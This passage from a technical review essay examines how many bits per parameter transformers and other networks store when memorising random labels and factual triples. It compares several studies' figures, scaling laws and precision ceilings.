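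Ordinary fine-tuning uses very little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold over 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples. When trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, it stored about 57 bits at the same accuracy.

Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the information in arbitrary two-digit codes planted in the data. GRPO stored none of it, because it rewards only answers that the model itself generates, and the model almost never generated the correct codes.

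### A figure below one bit

Song and Ye got a much lower number, about 0.785 bits per parameter, from random labels. The transformers in this test had 5,550 to 20,658 parameters by their formula for model size. Each example had four random input tokens and one random label out of 115, which carries 6.85 bits. For each model, they took the highest total number of bits stored over eight dataset sizes, and 0.785 is the slope of a line through these maxima.

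The small models and the single label per input may be part of the explanation, but neither can be all of it, because Basareh and colleagues stored about two bits per parameter in models of similar size that also predicted one token per input.

The training recipe seems a more likely cause. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step. A weight that the data stopped reinforcing would lose half its size in about 700 steps. They also used dropout, which switched off a random fifth of the feed-forward signals during training and so encouraged redundant storage. Both techniques are meant to discourage memorisation. Training also ended once the loss had stopped improving for 100 passes through the data.

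Song and Ye's scoring may have lowered their figure further, because a confident wrong answer can subtract an unlimited number of bits from their total, while Tan and colleagues count a badly predicted sequence as zero. Song and Ye kept 0.785 as a fixed reference value when they varied the weight decay, so their experiments do not separate these causes. They describe their maxima as the storage they achieved, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

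Earlier training can also limit how much a network learns. *Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) distinguishes what an architecture could learn in principle from what a network can still learn starting from its current weights, an ability that often declines over a long series of tasks.

### Does logarithmic width break linear scaling?

A figure in bits per parameter is useful only if storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Attri and Guth's image classifiers come fairly close to this. The width they needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images. The number of weights grows as the square of the width, so the number of weights needed grew roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of images.

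Basareh and colleagues seem to have found a far better result. Their facts are triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). There are $n$ entities and three relations, and each pair of subject and relation has one randomly chosen object, which makes $N=3n$ facts. For 11 values of $N$ from 45 to 49,920, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. They tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay automatically, with 60 trials for each of two types of schedule. Each run lasted up to 40,000 updates, and every update used the whole dataset.

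The necessary width $d$ grew only from about 3 to 19, and followed

$$d\approx2.756\,\ln(N+80.6)-10.09.$$

A statistical test rejected a power law, but only with the datasets of 12,480 facts or more. The attention and feed-forward layers have $12d^2+15d$ weights, so the number of weights grows as $(\log N)^2$, more slowly than the $\sqrt N$ that theory requires for the worst case.

But these layers cannot store the facts. At $N=49{,}920$, each object is one of 16,640 entities and carries about 14 bits, so the facts contain about 700,000 bits in total. The layers have 4,617 weights, so each weight would need to hold 152 bits, more than four times what a 32-bit number can hold.

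Most of the storage is in the embedding table, which gives every entity and relation its own row of $d$ numbers. For the largest dataset, the table has about 316,000 parameters, 99 per cent of the model. Dividing the bits stored by all the model's parameters gives 2.18 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues also report this calculation, getting between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter from 1,560 facts upwards, with signs of levelling off.

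The logarithmic law even follows from linear scaling. Each entity is the subject of three facts, which contain $3\log_2 n$ bits, and it brings its own $d$ parameters. If a parameter holds $c$ bits and the table makes up nearly the whole model, then

$$d\approx\frac{3\log_2 n}{c}.$$

With $c=2.18$ and 16,640 entities, this gives a width of 19.3, compared with a measured width of 19.0. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that such a design can work. The design places the answers for all $R$ relations side by side in the subject's row, and the feed-forward layers only select the right one. It needs a width of $6R\log N+1$. Dense associative memories with exponential capacity also look far less efficient once one counts the numbers that hold the patterns.

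Another of their experiments allows a direct check. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the mix of entities and relations, which shrank the vocabulary up to 48-fold. Their widths imply the following totals:

| Entities | Relations | Width needed | All parameters | Bits in the facts | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 55,800 | 121,400 | 2.2 |
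| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 50,200 | 106,800 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 40,400 | 84,500 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 33,600 | 60,700 | 1.8 |

With a small table, the other layers have to store the data, and the width rises more than sevenfold, but the number of bits per parameter hardly changes.

Results for depth were similar. At a width of 8, going from one layer to 16 raised the largest dataset that a model could memorise from 730 facts to 4,850, far less than 16-fold. When all parameters and bits are counted, however, models stored about 2.0 bits per parameter with one layer, 2.4 with two or four, and 1.9 with 16. The table grows with the dataset, and each fact contains more information because there are more entities to choose from. Training was also less stable in deeper models and used more of its budget, so the figures for many layers may be too low.

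So the result does not contradict linear scaling. The totals that Basareh and colleagues report give little support to their suggestion that large language models may have much greater knowledge capacity than earlier estimates indicated. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, and most names take several tokens, so it cannot add a row of parameters for every new person or place.

Some architectures may store more per parameter. OLMo-3, a newer architecture, memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14. This is roughly 5.3 bits per parameter if the model uses one table for both input and output, or 2.7 if it uses two.

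The experiments also show that a researcher with a limited budget could easily mistake the effects of incomplete tuning or random batches for a law of storage. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the necessary width grew as about $N^{0.75}$. The table alone would then grow as $N^{1.75}$, and bits per parameter would fall steadily as the dataset grew. With random batches, one unlucky draw could set training back by many steps.

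They presented each fact up to 40,000 times, so short training is unlikely to explain why they found 2.2 bits rather than 3.5. The lower figure is probably due to their requirement that every fact be right. Tan and colleagues' results with an adapter trained on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, show how much such a requirement can matter. The adapter stored 98 per cent of a dataset with 1 bit per trainable parameter, 93 per cent of one with 2 bits, and 54 per cent of one with 4 bits. It stored the most in total, 2.2 bits per parameter, when it was missing almost half of the data.

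### The distance from the ceilings

The most basic ceiling is the size of the file. A 16-bit weight cannot store more than 16 bits, however good the training is.

| Measurement | Bits stored per parameter | Bits available | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit training | 3.83 | 32 | 12% |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit training | 3.51 | 16 | 22% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 8 bits | 2 | 8 | 25% |
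| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 4 | 18% |

Precision does not limit how much 16-bit and 32-bit models store, because adding bits barely increases storage and removing half of them does not reduce it. Precision begins to limit storage somewhere below 8 bits.

Part of the gap arises because the ceiling counts weight settings separately even when they give the same function. Swapping hidden units accounts for very little of this. In the eight-layer model with 6.86 million parameters, each feed-forward layer would have 1,024 hidden units in the standard design. The possible orderings of these units account for about 8,800 bits per layer, or 70,000 bits in all, in a file of 110 million bits. Other exact symmetries waste more, but far less than three quarters of the file. The larger loss probably comes from settings that differ only in the least significant digits of the weights and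 give almost the same predictions.

The limits from learning theory are far higher still, both for expressive capacity and for the square-root constructions. But expressive capacity also counts functions that differ only on inputs outside the training set. A threshold unit with 100 inputs has an expressive capacity of 94 bits per parameter but can fit only about two random labels per weight, so two bits per weight is the fair limit for the data it can store.

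Nobody has calculated the corresponding figure for a transformer with several layers, so its true ceiling could be much closer to 4 bits than to 16. (That Allen-Zhu and Li also found 2 bits per parameter looks like a coincidence, since no known argument connects the two numbers.)

Optimisation clearly affects how much a trained network stores. Ten times as many presentations doubled the storage of facts, and thorough tuning changed the apparent scaling law. A model also becomes harder to fill as it nears its capacity. Song and Ye found that memorising random labels took about $12\,e^{11.1f}$ passes, where $f$ is the share of the model's estimated capacity that the labels take up. This is about 37 passes at $f=0.1$ and 3,100 at $f=0.5$. Basareh and colleagues saw the same steep rise as they approached the minimum width.

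More of the same training would not close the gap to 16 bits, however. The full model of Tan and colleagues was gaining 2 to 4 per cent per doubling of training length at the end. If it kept gaining 3 per cent for ten more doublings, which would take a thousand times as long, it would reach about 5.3 bits per parameter. Going far beyond that would take a different training method, or an architecture that makes the fine digits of its parameters easier to use.

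In simple cases, gradient descent comes within a constant factor of the storage limit. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that, for short sequences, a trained one-layer transformer reaches the optimal rate, storing a number of facts proportional to the embedding dimension times the width of the feed-forward layer.

These direct measurements all come from fairly small models, and the evidence for large ones is indirect. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models of a given size did no better than older ones, although their reasoning had improved.

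That is what one would expect if facts take up a fixed amount of room. But quiz accuracy does not measure storage in bits, and Li takes the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from the earlier studies. At 3.5 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.5 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text, about 2,000 times as much.
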